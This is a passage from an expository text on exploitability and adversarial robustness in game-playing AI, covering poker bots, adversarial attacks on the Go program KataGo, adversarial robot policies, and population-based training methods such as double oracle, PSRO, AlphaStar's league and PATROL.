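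*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, a test that needs less computation. The tester first treats all the private hands the program might hold as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, the tester looks up how likely the program was to take that action with each hand, and updates the probabilities of the hands. On its own turn, the tester calculates the value of each possible bet, assuming that the program may fold immediately but that there is no further betting. It then makes the best bet, calls or folds, whichever is worth most. These are all legal moves, so the tester's winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

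The programs did remarkably badly. A player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand, but each of the four competition programs lost more than 3,180. Slumbot, which came second in the 2016 competition, had lost only 12 per hand to the winner. Local best response won 4,020 from it. The third-placed program, Act1, lost to Slumbot in direct play but gave up less in the test, about 3,300. (The competition winner was not among the programs tested.)

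Most of the losses came from grouping the cards. The tester won its 4,020 from Slumbot using only folds, calls, bets the size of the pot and bets of all remaining chips. Slumbot's model almost certainly included those bets, so the tester did not need bets that the model left out.

A fifth program kept every card distinct but knew only those four actions. A full best response limited to the same actions could win only 90 from it. The local version lost 536 even though a winning response existed, so a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. When the local version could use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403. Like the guard's third door, the extra bet sizes were options that the program's strategy had not accounted for.

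### No-limit play since 2016

Newer programs avoid a fixed list of bets. GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program, computes its strategy during play for the bets that occur. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that it beat Slumbot by 194 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 150,000 hands, about four times what a strong professional typically wins. The paper describes the program's exploitability as close to zero, but no margin of victory over Slumbot can establish that.

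They offer the program as an opponent for testing others, but explain that such matches detect only one kind of mistake. An equilibrium opponent profits at once if a player takes an action that an equilibrium player would never take. It gains nothing if the player takes the right actions with the wrong frequencies, as the nit does in Kuhn poker. When Provost and colleagues tested general-purpose language models in March 2026, the best one lost 0.16 big blinds per hand. The models rarely mixed their actions, so an opponent who studied them could probably have won more.

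Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games*, trained a neural network by self-play to choose bets from a continuous range. It learns several bell curves over bet sizes and the probability of using each. To prevent cycling without having to average networks, their method penalises the strategy $\pi$ for moving away from a reference strategy $\pi^M$, called the magnet. For the choice among a fixed set of actions, each player maximises

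$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a)-\eta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi^M),$$

where $q(a)$ is the value of an action, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between the two strategies and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong enough penalty, training settles on a single solution. That solution is not an equilibrium of the original game, but replacing the magnet with it and repeating the process moves towards one. Kubíček and colleagues prove a version of this only for simpler games that have an equilibrium without randomisation.

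After four days of training on one graphics processor, the network played 900,000 hands against an improved Slumbot. It won an average of 13.5 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 36.7, so the two were about equal. It had started with almost no knowledge of poker, whereas Slumbot was the product of years of work. Their close match doesn't mean they are equally exploitable.

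### An even match between unequal defences

A 2026 experiment with another card game shows how far the two measures can diverge. In Legends of Code and Magic, players battle with decks they have built, and there are about $2^{101}$ possible combinations of hidden cards at the start of a battle. The 2022 champion, ByteRL, is a neural network that picks each move without looking ahead. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) built an agent that guesses the hidden cards many times, simulates the opponent's reply to each possible plan for its own turn, and picks the plan with the best average outcome. Rubin calls the search unsound because no theorem guarantees that it approaches an equilibrium.

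In 10,000 games under competition time limits, Rubin's agent won 51.35%, a barely measurable advantage. Rubin then froze each defence and trained an attacker against it. An attacker would win about half its games against a perfect defence. The attacker won 90.1% of games against ByteRL, but 61.9% against the search agent with 16 guesses and 69.3% with 64.

The comparison has some flaws. The search agents under attack knew which cards were in the opponent's deck. That knowledge also raises their win rate against ByteRL to about 60%. Rubin trained only one attacker per defence, so the difference between 16 and 64 guesses may be chance. The gap of 21 to 28 points between ByteRL and the search agents is harder to dismiss, though all of these agents are far from equilibrium.

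### Profit that equilibrium play gives up

Equilibrium play wins less from a weak opponent than a strategy that exploits the opponent's mistakes. In Kuhn poker, the equilibrium strategy wins 0.14 chips per hand from a player who never bets and folds to every bet, whereas always betting would win one chip.

Murgoci and colleagues trained AlphaExploitem, a neural network, to collect more of this profit. It reads the record of earlier hands against the same opponent before choosing an action. In training it played against strong past versions of itself, a wider collection of older versions, and hand-written weak players such as the nit and the maniac. The researchers tested it on Kuhn poker and on Leduc poker, which has six cards, two rounds of betting and one shared card. The table shows average winnings in chips per hand against the weak players from training and against new ones. The last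 column averages what a best response could win from each player.

| Opponents | Equilibrium strategy | AlphaExploitem | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, from training | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Leduc, from training | 0.41 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new | 0.53 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

The same network won about half as much in Leduc when the researchers hid the earlier hands from it, so much of the gain comes from learning how the opponent plays.

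The researchers tested AlphaExploitem's safety by playing it against an equilibrium strategy, and in Leduc it came close to breaking even. This is weak evidence of safety, because the nit, an overly cautious player, also breaks even against equilibrium. A deliberate adversary might play like a nit for fifty hands and then exploit the way AlphaExploitem had adapted. One of the new Kuhn opponents alternated between two styles every 50 hands, but it switched on a fixed schedule, regardless of how AlphaExploitem played.

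### Removing actions

An equilibrium guarantee also depends on the player keeping every action the game allows. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, trained an adversary to delete one of the first player's legal actions at decision points of its choice. An attacker might do something similar by disabling a motor or blocking access to software. The victims had first learned by self-play with every action available, and both players continued to learn while the adversary deleted actions. The table gives the first player's average winnings per hand.

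| Learning method | Kuhn, all actions | Kuhn, some removed | Leduc, all actions | Leduc, some removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.05 | −0.98 | +0.05 | −3.50 |
| PPO | −0.05 | −0.85 | −0.08 | −3.32 |
| NFSP | +0.12 | −0.45 | −0.01 | −1.58 |

Q-learning and PPO are standard reinforcement learning methods that do not aim for an equilibrium. NFSP does, by training best responses and averaging them, and it lost the least. But none of the victims was a computed equilibrium like Cepheus, and the scores with all actions available do not measure how close the victims were to an equilibrium. The score of −0.05 in Kuhn poker matches the value of the game, −1/18, but two equally exploitable players can produce the same average.

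Being closer to equilibrium would not have helped much in Kuhn poker. A player there chooses between two actions, so an adversary that removes one forces the other, even on an exact equilibrium player. The adversary learned to make the first player check and then call any bet with a jack, check and then fold to any bet with a king, and always bet with a queen. A best response to this play wins 7/6 of a chip per hand, close to the loss of about one chip that Kujur measured.

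Larger games leave the victim some choice, so it matters more which actions the adversary removes. In a version of Leduc poker with 40 cards, a victim trained with a neural network lost 0.63 chips per hand when actions were removed at random and 3.00 when the adversary chose them. In standard Leduc, the adversary cost a Q-learning victim 1.71 chips per hand using only public information and 2.30 when it could also see the victim's private card.

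Kujur also found that victims did not recover with more training. Applying the learned deletions to a finished Leduc player cost it 0.58 per hand, but the cost rose to 2.65 when training continued. This is probably partly because the opponent was also learning, and had found out which moves the victim could no longer make. Training with actions missing at random gave modest protection in one test and none in another.

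Kujur notes that CFR would have to solve the altered game to be a defence. The solution would make the best use of the remaining actions, but even optimal play may lose heavily on average.

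## Superhuman Go programs beaten by weak opponents

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Both players see the whole board, so perfect play doesn't require randomising, as it does in poker. The game is zero-sum, and on each turn an opponent can only pass or place a stone on one of at most 361 points.

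*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives two more reasons to expect robustness: the best programs are far stronger than any person, and average and worst-case performance don't fundamentally conflict, since perfect play would be best for both. The programs also learn by self-play, and idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium. But the proofs cover methods such as responding exactly to the average of all past play, which nobody can do in a game with about $10^{172}$ positions.

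### An adversary trained against a frozen program

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. Its neural network estimates, for any position, the probability of each next move and who will win. Before moving, KataGo uses the network to explore possible continuations in a tree search, and the number of visits measures how much it searches. Without search, the strongest network of June 2022 was about as good as one of Europe's top 100 players. With 4,096 visits per move, it was much stronger than the best humans. Training it took the equivalent of about 21,700 days on one V100 graphics processor.

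Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent for this network alone. They could run the network on any position but could not read its weights. Their method works like this:

1. Give the adversary a small network with random weights.
2. Let it play against a frozen copy of KataGo, and train it only on its own moves.
3. When the adversary searches ahead, use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
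4. Once the adversary wins often enough, switch to a later version of KataGo or let KataGo search more.

The first adversary took only 20.4 GPU-days to train and won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which let the adversary end the game while ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues fixed this by preventing KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and then repeated the attack.

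The second adversary found what became known as the cyclic attack. It builds a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones, and the adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, often just by capturing the small group inside, but it keeps predicting a win until it is too late. The adversary won over 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 72% when it used 10 million.

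This adversary is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who themselves lose to KataGo. A single rating scale cannot represent such a loop. The attack also worked on other leading programs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

If both sides play black equally often, a perfect player wins at least half its games against anyone. KataGo lost 97% of its games against a weak opponent, so its exploitability is at least 47 percentage points.

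### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack, a defence that Tseng and colleagues call positional adversarial training. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other versions of the attack. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's website, a KataGo network from May 2023, playing without search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original adversary.

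By the end of 2023, the original adversary no longer won any games against a KataGo network that used search. Tseng and colleagues then retrained the adversary against the defended program, which raised its win rate from 0% to 92% and took 8% as much computation as the defence. They don't give the number of visits KataGo used in the 92% result, but their detailed results show that the adversaries won less often when KataGo searched more.

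In February 2024, the developer added positions from two new adversaries to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, one of these adversaries won only 3% of games, down from 65%, and the other lost all 200 test games. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary, which won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits. It too used a cyclic attack, but with a larger, oblong ring.

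This adversary took 3,671 GPU-days to train, including the earlier training it built on, or 9% of the 41,511 used to train the KataGo network. Only 293 of the adversary's GPU-days went into retraining it against that network, so an attacker who already has an older adversary can adapt it with under 1% of the defender's computation. But nearly all of KataGo's training went into learning Go, so these comparisons overstate the computation used for defence.

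### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A defence against one known attack may simply need training on more attacks. Tseng and colleagues therefore alternated between training KataGo and training its adversary, starting with the undefended network of June 2022 and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. When KataGo's win rate stopped improving, they froze it and trained the adversary against the new version. They ran nine rounds.

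With 256 visits, KataGo soon beat the adversary it was training against in over 95% of games, though it rarely reached 100%. The alternation didn't cycle as it did for the linear classifier. Each new version of KataGo could still beat the earlier adversaries, probably because games from all the previous rounds stayed in its training data.

The last adversary in the series still won 59% of games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also ran a fairer test of an outside attack by training a new adversary without access to the intermediate versions of KataGo, starting from an early adversary that had not yet discovered the cyclic attack. The new adversary won 81% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, a setting at which KataGo is well above superhuman strength, and its training took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended network. It had found another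 cyclic attack that leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture.

The 5% figure also compares the attack's compute with all of KataGo's training, including the compute used to learn Go in the first place. The nine rounds of adversarial training, including the original adversary, added about 6,600 GPU-days to the compute used for the undefended network. Training the new adversary took 1,401 GPU-days, about a fifth of that addition.

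Over the nine rounds of the defence, training adversaries to find attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, while training KataGo to resist them took 282. The defence also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play, although nothing in the game requires such a trade-off. The original network won 66% of games against the defended one when both used 4,096 visits.

### A transformer in place of convolutions

KataGo and the other programs that lost to the cyclic attack all use convolutional networks. These combine information from neighbouring points, layer by layer, so they may need many layers to connect the two sides of a large ring of stones. KataGo's developer suggested that these networks learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. A transformer lets every part of the board influence every other part directly, so it might avoid the problem.

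To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer by self-play for 563 GPU-days. They estimate that it was just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits, and at 65,536 visits it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had never faced a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After retraining, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

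Retraining the adversary took 409 GPU-days. Including its earlier training, the adversary used more than four times as much computation as the defending transformer, which had trained only briefly. Still, the result shows that convolutions are not necessary for the weakness.

A deeper transformer might still do better, but the researchers doubt that a few more layers would help, because this transformer also misjudged rings on small boards. In one 11 by 11 position that Black should win, it estimated at 512 visits that White had a 79.9% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate correctly fell to 1.7%.

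Ju, Wu and colleagues got a more encouraging result by mixing convolutional and transformer layers in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024). Using 24 recorded games by the original adversary, they estimated a 23.91% probability of a successful attack on the mixed network, compared with 70.44% for a purely convolutional one. But these games came from an attack on a different network, and KataGo's defended networks also resisted the original adversary before losing to retrained ones.

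### More search and the gift attack

The table shows how often the adversaries won when KataGo searched less or more. The adversaries always used 600 visits.

| KataGo network | Adversary | Wins with less search by KataGo | Wins with more search by KataGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
| December 2023, hand-made positions | Retrained cyclic | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
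| May 2024, hand-made positions | Retrained cyclic, larger ring | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Last in the series | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | New, from an early adversary | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
| After nine rounds | New, from the original adversary | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 |

More search always helped KataGo, though it helped more against some attacks than others. The two new adversaries in the last rows almost stopped winning at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds did protect against a new adversary trained with limited compute. The rounds didn't remove the weakness, because the last adversary in the series still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The new adversaries' progress had also stalled, but this is weak evidence that more training wouldn't help them, because the original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days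 before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visit counts.

Without any search, the two new adversaries and the gift adversary described below won between 13% and 29% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, so the adversaries don't win simply by searching more than KataGo.

Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack while attacking the December 2023 network. The attack relies on two rules of Go. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent can never fill both. The superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position.

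The adversary leaves a group with only one eye inside KataGo's territory, where it should eventually die. KataGo then needlessly plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but the superko rule forbids this because it would repeat an earlier position. The adversary uses the extra turn to make a second eye, and the group survives. In one game on *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo made this mistake at move 344 and again at move 366, which lost it the game.

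The gift adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its win rate dropped sharply above about 1,000 visits. The consequences of KataGo's mistake appear within two or three moves, so a little more search reveals them. In a cyclic attack, the last chance to save the ring may come many moves before the capture, and the attacker can delay the capture further by making the surrounding groups harder to take. Pelrine managed the gift attack against KataGo at one visit per move but failed at 256 and 512. With the larger ring, he beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

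The gift attack does not involve rings, so even a complete defence against the cyclic attack would not have stopped it. KataGo's network receives the superko rule and the points where it forbids a move as input, but the developer found that changing the rule did not change the network's predictions in these positions. The rule almost never affects the result of a game, and similar shapes are usually harmless, so the network may have learned to ignore it.

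### Measuring robustness without a proof

Nobody can compute KataGo's best response, and no certificate covers its play. Tseng and colleagues instead propose three measures of robustness.

The first compares the program with people. A hypothetical observer who knows everything may ask a person of ordinary skill to take over the program's next few decisions. The program is not "human-robust" if there is a moment when that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do substantially better. The observer chooses the moment because the person could not be expected to know in advance where a much stronger player will go wrong. All the tested programs failed, since an amateur could defend against the attacks almost every time by capturing the group inside the ring or by not offering the gift.

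The second is the amount of computation an attacker needs. For a program $\pi$, it is

$$C_p(\pi)=\min_{\pi'}\big\{\text{computation to train }\pi' \;:\; \Pr[\pi'\text{ beats }\pi]\ge 1-p\big\},$$

where the adversary $\pi'$ may use no more computation per move than $\pi$. In practice, researchers can only find an upper bound, because a better training method might produce the same adversary for less. With $p=0.19$, for example, the new adversary's 81% win rate shows that $C_p$ is at most 1,401 GPU-days for the KataGo of the ninth round at 512 visits.

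Dividing this cost by the cost of training the defender makes programs of different sizes comparable. At $p=0.5$ the ratio need never exceed 1, since an attacker could repeat the defender's training and win half the games. An attacker who can read the weights can copy the program without any training, so a high cost is useful only if the weights stay secret.

The third measure is how quickly a program's win rate improves when it searches more. As a baseline, the researchers increased each program's search while it played a copy of itself with a fixed number of visits. Every defended program needed a larger increase in search to overcome its strongest adversary than to overcome its copy. Some programs did well on this measure against the gift adversary and the newcomer, although both adversaries had exposed mistakes that no amateur would make.

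These measures help someone decide whether to use a program, but they don't replace a worst-case guarantee. The compute needed to train an adversary depends on what attackers already have. Adapting an existing adversary to the May 2024 network took 293 GPU-days, which is a better guide to the compute a current attacker would need than the 3,671 GPU-days for all of that adversary's training.

### Why the defences don't generalise

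Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a transformer, a different type of network, had the same problem. In self-play, a program meets only opponents that evaluate positions as it does. If both sides wrongly evaluate rings as safe, neither will try to capture one, so neither loses a game because of the mistake. Training can then settle on a local solution in which neither side has an incentive to explore. Consistent with this explanation, the transformer became vulnerable early in its self-play training, and the weakness showed no sign of shrinking as the program got better at Go.

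KataGo's developer emphasises the lack of suitable training games. Rings differ in size, in the number of empty points around them, in whether they have an eye and in whether the group inside is safe, and these features can combine in a vast number of ways. Ordinary fights between groups are also extremely varied, but self-play explores them fairly well. Rings are rare in self-play, so the network learns little about them and has many separate weaknesses. An adversary finds one or two of these weaknesses more or less by chance and has little reason to look for others. The developer therefore thinks the exact form of any one attack matters little.

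A shortage of examples cannot fully explain KataGo's losses, because people need only a few examples to learn the defence. Someone who has learned to defend against the attack from one of the nine rounds can almost certainly defend against the attacks from all of them. KataGo trained on many games with rings and still lost when the shape inside the ring changed, because it had learned about particular rings without learning a general rule for judging them.

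These explanations support one another. Self-play produces few rings, and a program that generalises poorly would need to train on many. Nine rounds added too little variety because every adversary in the series used a cyclic attack. The transformer experiment is evidence against convolutions being the only cause, but the transformer also learned by self-play, so the experiment can't show whether the cause is self-play or a limit of neural networks in general.

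KataGo needs little compute to learn to resist any fixed attack, so Tseng and colleagues think training it on a large enough collection of attacks might make it fully robust. Finding those attacks would have to take much less compute than it does now. They also suggest training against a population of different opponents, or updating the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it.

### The networks of 2025 and 2026

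In April 2026, the KataGo project released a larger network trained by outside contributors, which is now the strongest on its website with a reliable rating. The project calculates ratings from games between a variety of KataGo networks, to reduce rock-paper-scissors effects. But all the opponents are KataGo networks, so the ratings don't measure how well a network resists an adversary trained to beat it. The June 2022 network was also the strongest of its time when it lost to the cyclic attack.

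Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played a match against KataGo in July 2026. He lost the first game badly but won the next two, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. The conditions favoured Shin, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and had five hours plus 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during Shin's turns.

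In the second game, Shin chose a long, complicated opening that left KataGo fewer chances to catch up, then protected the lead and won by 4.5 points. Because Shin played strong ordinary Go, the match shows how well KataGo plays with a handicap against an expert, but not whether the cyclic weakness remains.

Another champion, Ke Jie, said in a livestream that someone who pretends to play badly can still beat the strongest programs. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), Ke explained that people had copied the method from weak programs trained to beat strong ones. The player makes chaotic moves, the program follows along, and its position gradually collapses. Ke said this could work even if the program started with nine extra stones. His description resembles the known attacks, but a livestream remark is much weaker evidence than a series of recorded games against one of the 2026 networks.

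## Training against a growing population of opponents

Researchers trained adversaries against frozen game-playing policies before anyone attacked KataGo. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) attacked simulated robots that wrestle, take penalty kicks and block each other's way. The robots had learned by self-play against older versions of their opponents, which left weaknesses that a far less experienced opponent could find. One remedy is to keep every opponent found so far and train against a mixture of them. This leads to an equilibrium when the calculations are exact, but it may not with neural networks. Two defences published in 2023 were designed to restore a guarantee.

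### Opponents that win by falling over

In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finishing line and a blocker tries to stop it. Each robot observes the positions of the other's joints. The blocker that had learned alongside the runner won 47% of games. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it by reinforcement learning, with access to the runner's actions but not its weights. The new blocker won 86% of games without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. Training the new blocker took 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the original robots.

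To see why it worked, the researchers hid the adversary's position from the runner, which saw a typical starting position instead. The runner then won 99% of games. Hiding the ordinary blocker's position had the opposite effect, raising that blocker's win rate to 78%. The adversary was therefore winning by influencing what the runner saw. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so an unfamiliar sight alone was not enough to beat the runner.

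In the penalty shoot-out, the adversary also won from the ground. In sumo, falling over loses the bout, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of bouts. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of bouts, less often than ordinary opponents did. Adversaries did much worse when both wrestlers had four legs. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary controlling only 15 of the numbers its victim observes, instead of 24. But four-legged robots are also harder to topple, which may explain some or all of the difference.

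Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. When the runner trained against both opponents, the ordinary blocker won 57% of games, compared with just under half before. New adversaries trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the original had. The original adversary had won by confusing the runner. Retraining removed that weakness, so the new adversaries had to trip the runner up instead.

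The 86% win rate also shows that the runner and its training partner were not in equilibrium, because in equilibrium no blocker could have done better against the runner than the partner did. Gleave and colleagues suggested continually adding new agents to a pool of training opponents.

### The double oracle algorithm

Double oracle, introduced in 2003, builds such a pool systematically. An oracle here is any procedure that returns a best response. For a two-player zero-sum game, the algorithm works like this:

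1. Give each side a list containing one strategy.
2. Work out how every strategy on one list does against every strategy on the other, and solve this small game for an equilibrium.
3. For each side, search the full game for a best response to the other side's equilibrium mixture.
4. If neither best response improves on the equilibrium result, stop. Otherwise add the best responses to the lists and return to step 2.

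In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, both sides can start with rock.

| Round | Each side's list | Equilibrium of the small game | Best response in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper, which earns 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors, which earns 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | Each with probability 1/3 | Nothing earns more than 0 |

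In the second round, paper beats rock and draws with itself, so neither side has a reason to play rock. Adding scissors makes rock useful again. A player who kept only the latest best response would cycle endlessly from rock to paper to scissors and back, as the guard and the thief did with their doors. Double oracle keeps the old strategies, so the third small game includes all three moves, and its solution is the equilibrium of the full game.

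The algorithm stops when no strategy in the full game improves on either side's result. This guarantees that both sides have zero exploitability, even if their lists omit nearly every strategy. In a finite game it must eventually stop, because it can only add finitely many strategies. It saved no work in rock-paper-scissors, where it had to list every strategy, but it is useful when the equilibrium uses only a few of them.

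Frost, Amir and Bopardikar (2026), in *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag*, describe a game in which attackers try to reach a flag and defenders try to catch them. The attackers choose among three routing rules. Every defender follows one fixed rule, heading for the nearest attacker it can see, but the defence may hide parts of the map from each defender before play starts. With one defender on a 12-point grid, there are up to $2^{12}=4{,}096$ views of the map. With two defenders and 200 points, there are up to $2^{400}$, or about $10^{120}$.

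On the small grid, the defence began by showing its defender the whole map, and the attacker captured the flag whether it took the shortest path or an evasive one. The algorithm then found one view that stopped only the evasive attacker and another that stopped only the shortest-path attacker. Choosing between these two views with equal probability limited the attacker to 0.5 captures on average. Two more views, bringing the total to five, each stopped both attackers and reduced the average to zero. Some views worked by hiding the attacker at a critical moment, so that the defender waited in a good position instead of giving chase.

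### When the best response is learned

Frost and colleagues could find the attacker's best response exactly by comparing three rules. The defence had too many views to compare, so they trained a neural network to construct one. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a 2017 extension of double oracle, takes this approach, using reinforcement learning to find the best responses. Its lists contain trained policies, and the results in the small game come from simulated play.

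The guarantee now depends on how good the learned responses are. Exact best responses lead to a Nash equilibrium. If every response is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, the result is an approximate equilibrium with an error of the same order. But reinforcement learning normally provides no such bound. Frost and colleagues therefore call their solution an "empirical equilibrium", meaning that the training procedure could not find an improvement.

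Suppose the learner in rock-paper-scissors fails to discover scissors in the second round. The algorithm stops, and both sides always play paper. Within the lists nobody can gain anything, but in the full game each side could gain 1 by switching to scissors. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), in *Virtual Double Oracle*, separate these two quantities:

$$\text{exploitability in the full game}=\text{exploitability within the lists}+\varepsilon_{\text{missed}}.$$

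The last term, which is 2 in this example, is how much more the two sides could gain from unlisted strategies. Solving the small game more accurately reduces only the first term.

On a 200-point street map, the method reduced the average number of captures from 1.40 to 0.65 over ten random starting arrangements. For some arrangements it found no improvement, and Frost and colleagues couldn't always tell whether none existed or the network had missed it. They could rule out a missed improvement when a defence allowed no captures, since the number can't fall below zero. Even then, they could conclude only that the defence was optimal against the attackers' three routing rules, provided the simulated results were accurate.

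Errors in learned responses also affect how much weight a new strategy should get. Large programs often adjust the mixture gradually, using weights like those of Freund and Schapire. An earlier method resets all the weights to equal values whenever it adds a strategy. Wang and colleagues give the new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been included from the start. This takes only one calculation, because a strategy's total past payoff equals the number of rounds times its payoff against the opponent's average strategy. If two old strategies have weights 2 and 1 and the new one would have had weight 3, their probabilities become 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2.

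With $k$ strategies and $T$ rounds, this improves the bound on exploitability within the lists from the order of $\sqrt{k\ln k/T}$ to $\sqrt{k/T}$, if the weights of new strategies don't disrupt the mixture too much. The proof requires exact payoffs. When the researchers replaced a tenth of each best response's decisions with random ones, the method did worse than equal weights in Leduc poker and in Goofspiel, a small bidding game. Giving history less influence fixed this, but the best setting differed from game to game, and the researchers chose it after seeing the results.

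*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how badly a learned oracle can do. The game was 1,000 consecutive throws of rock-paper-scissors, and a policy could react to the opponent's earlier throws. Throwing at random is still an equilibrium in this game. After 20 rounds of training, each method played against 43 hand-written programs from past competitions. The table gives points per match, averaged over five training runs.

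| Source of the best responses | Average result against all 43 | Loss to the most damaging one |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (standard PSRO) | −109 | 423 |
| Language model writing code, with repeated corrections | +160 | 38 |
| Language model writing code, with evolutionary search | +51 | 25 |

A player who throws at random would break even in both columns, so standard PSRO ended up far worse than no training. The language model had an advantage because its general training had probably exposed it to strategies for this game. The code it writes is also easier to inspect than a neural network. The last column measures the worst result against only 43 fixed programs, so an opponent trained against any of these policies might win more.

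### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight without seeing the whole map. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top human rank, with all three of the game's races, placing it above 99.8% of ranked players. It trained in a league, a method that Hennes and colleagues consider a variant of PSRO.

The league's main agents are meant to play well against everybody. They train against themselves and frozen past members of the league, and play more games against the opponents that beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, look for weaknesses. Main exploiters play against the main agents and need to beat only them. League exploiters look for strategies that beat the league as a whole. A frozen copy of each successful exploiter joins the league, so the main agents have to keep defending against it. Exploiters periodically restart from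 a policy that imitates human play, which helps them find different weaknesses.

An exploiter is an approximate best response, but it doesn't have to be good at StarCraft in general. An attack that works only against the current main agent is still useful because it exposes a flaw in that agent. Self-play would rarely produce such an attack, since a trick that fails against most opponents earns little reward in training.

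DeepMind tested parts of this design in a smaller setting with one map and one race. Adding exploiters raised the main agents' rating and made the league less exploitable. Agents trained by self-play alone also achieved a good rating, but they could lose to their own earlier versions. These comparisons are better evidence of robustness than the Grandmaster rank, because the people who met AlphaStar online could not practise against a frozen copy for millions of games.

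### A defence that aims for the equilibrium

In *PATROL*, presented at USENIX Security, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) proposed what they called the first provable defence against adversarial policies. They argued that repeated retraining isn't enough because it can cycle, as the guard and the thief did. In their experiments, retraining had not settled after ten rounds in You Shall Not Pass, Pong or StarCraft II.

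PATROL keeps a pool of $K$ policies for each player. In every round, each policy trains against the opposing policy that currently does it the most damage. At the end, it plays all the policies against one another and returns the strongest for each player. Unlike in double oracle, the pool has a fixed size and its members keep changing.

If $V$ is the first player's expected reward, the theorem says that training converges to a pair of policies $\pi^1_*$ and $\pi^2_*$ such that, for every $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$,

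$$V(\pi^1,\pi^2_*)-\varepsilon\ \le\ V(\pi^1_*,\pi^2_*)\ \le\ V(\pi^1_*,\pi^2)+\varepsilon.$$

The right-hand inequality provides the defence, because it means that whatever policy $\pi^2$ an attacker trains, the first player earns at most $\varepsilon$ less than against its own training partner. The $\varepsilon$ comes from estimating rewards and shrinks with more simulated games. The bound is relative to the result against that partner, so the guaranteed win rate can be low. In You Shall Not Pass, one of PATROL's policies won only 24% of games against its partner, so even an exact equilibrium would guarantee that player no more than 24%.

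The proof assumes that the game is zero-sum, that rewards vary smoothly with the policies and that training steps are small enough. It also assumes a "reasonable large" pool, and on that basis treats the most damaging opponent in the pool as the most damaging one possible. This is a very strong assumption, because the main difficulty is that nobody knows the best response. The experiments used two policies per side ($K=2$). Guo and colleagues checked this choice by playing one of the trained policies against a fixed opponent. It won 33% of games when trained with one policy per side, 42% with two and 44% with three. This suggests that a third policy adds little strength, but doesn't show that the pool contains a best response.

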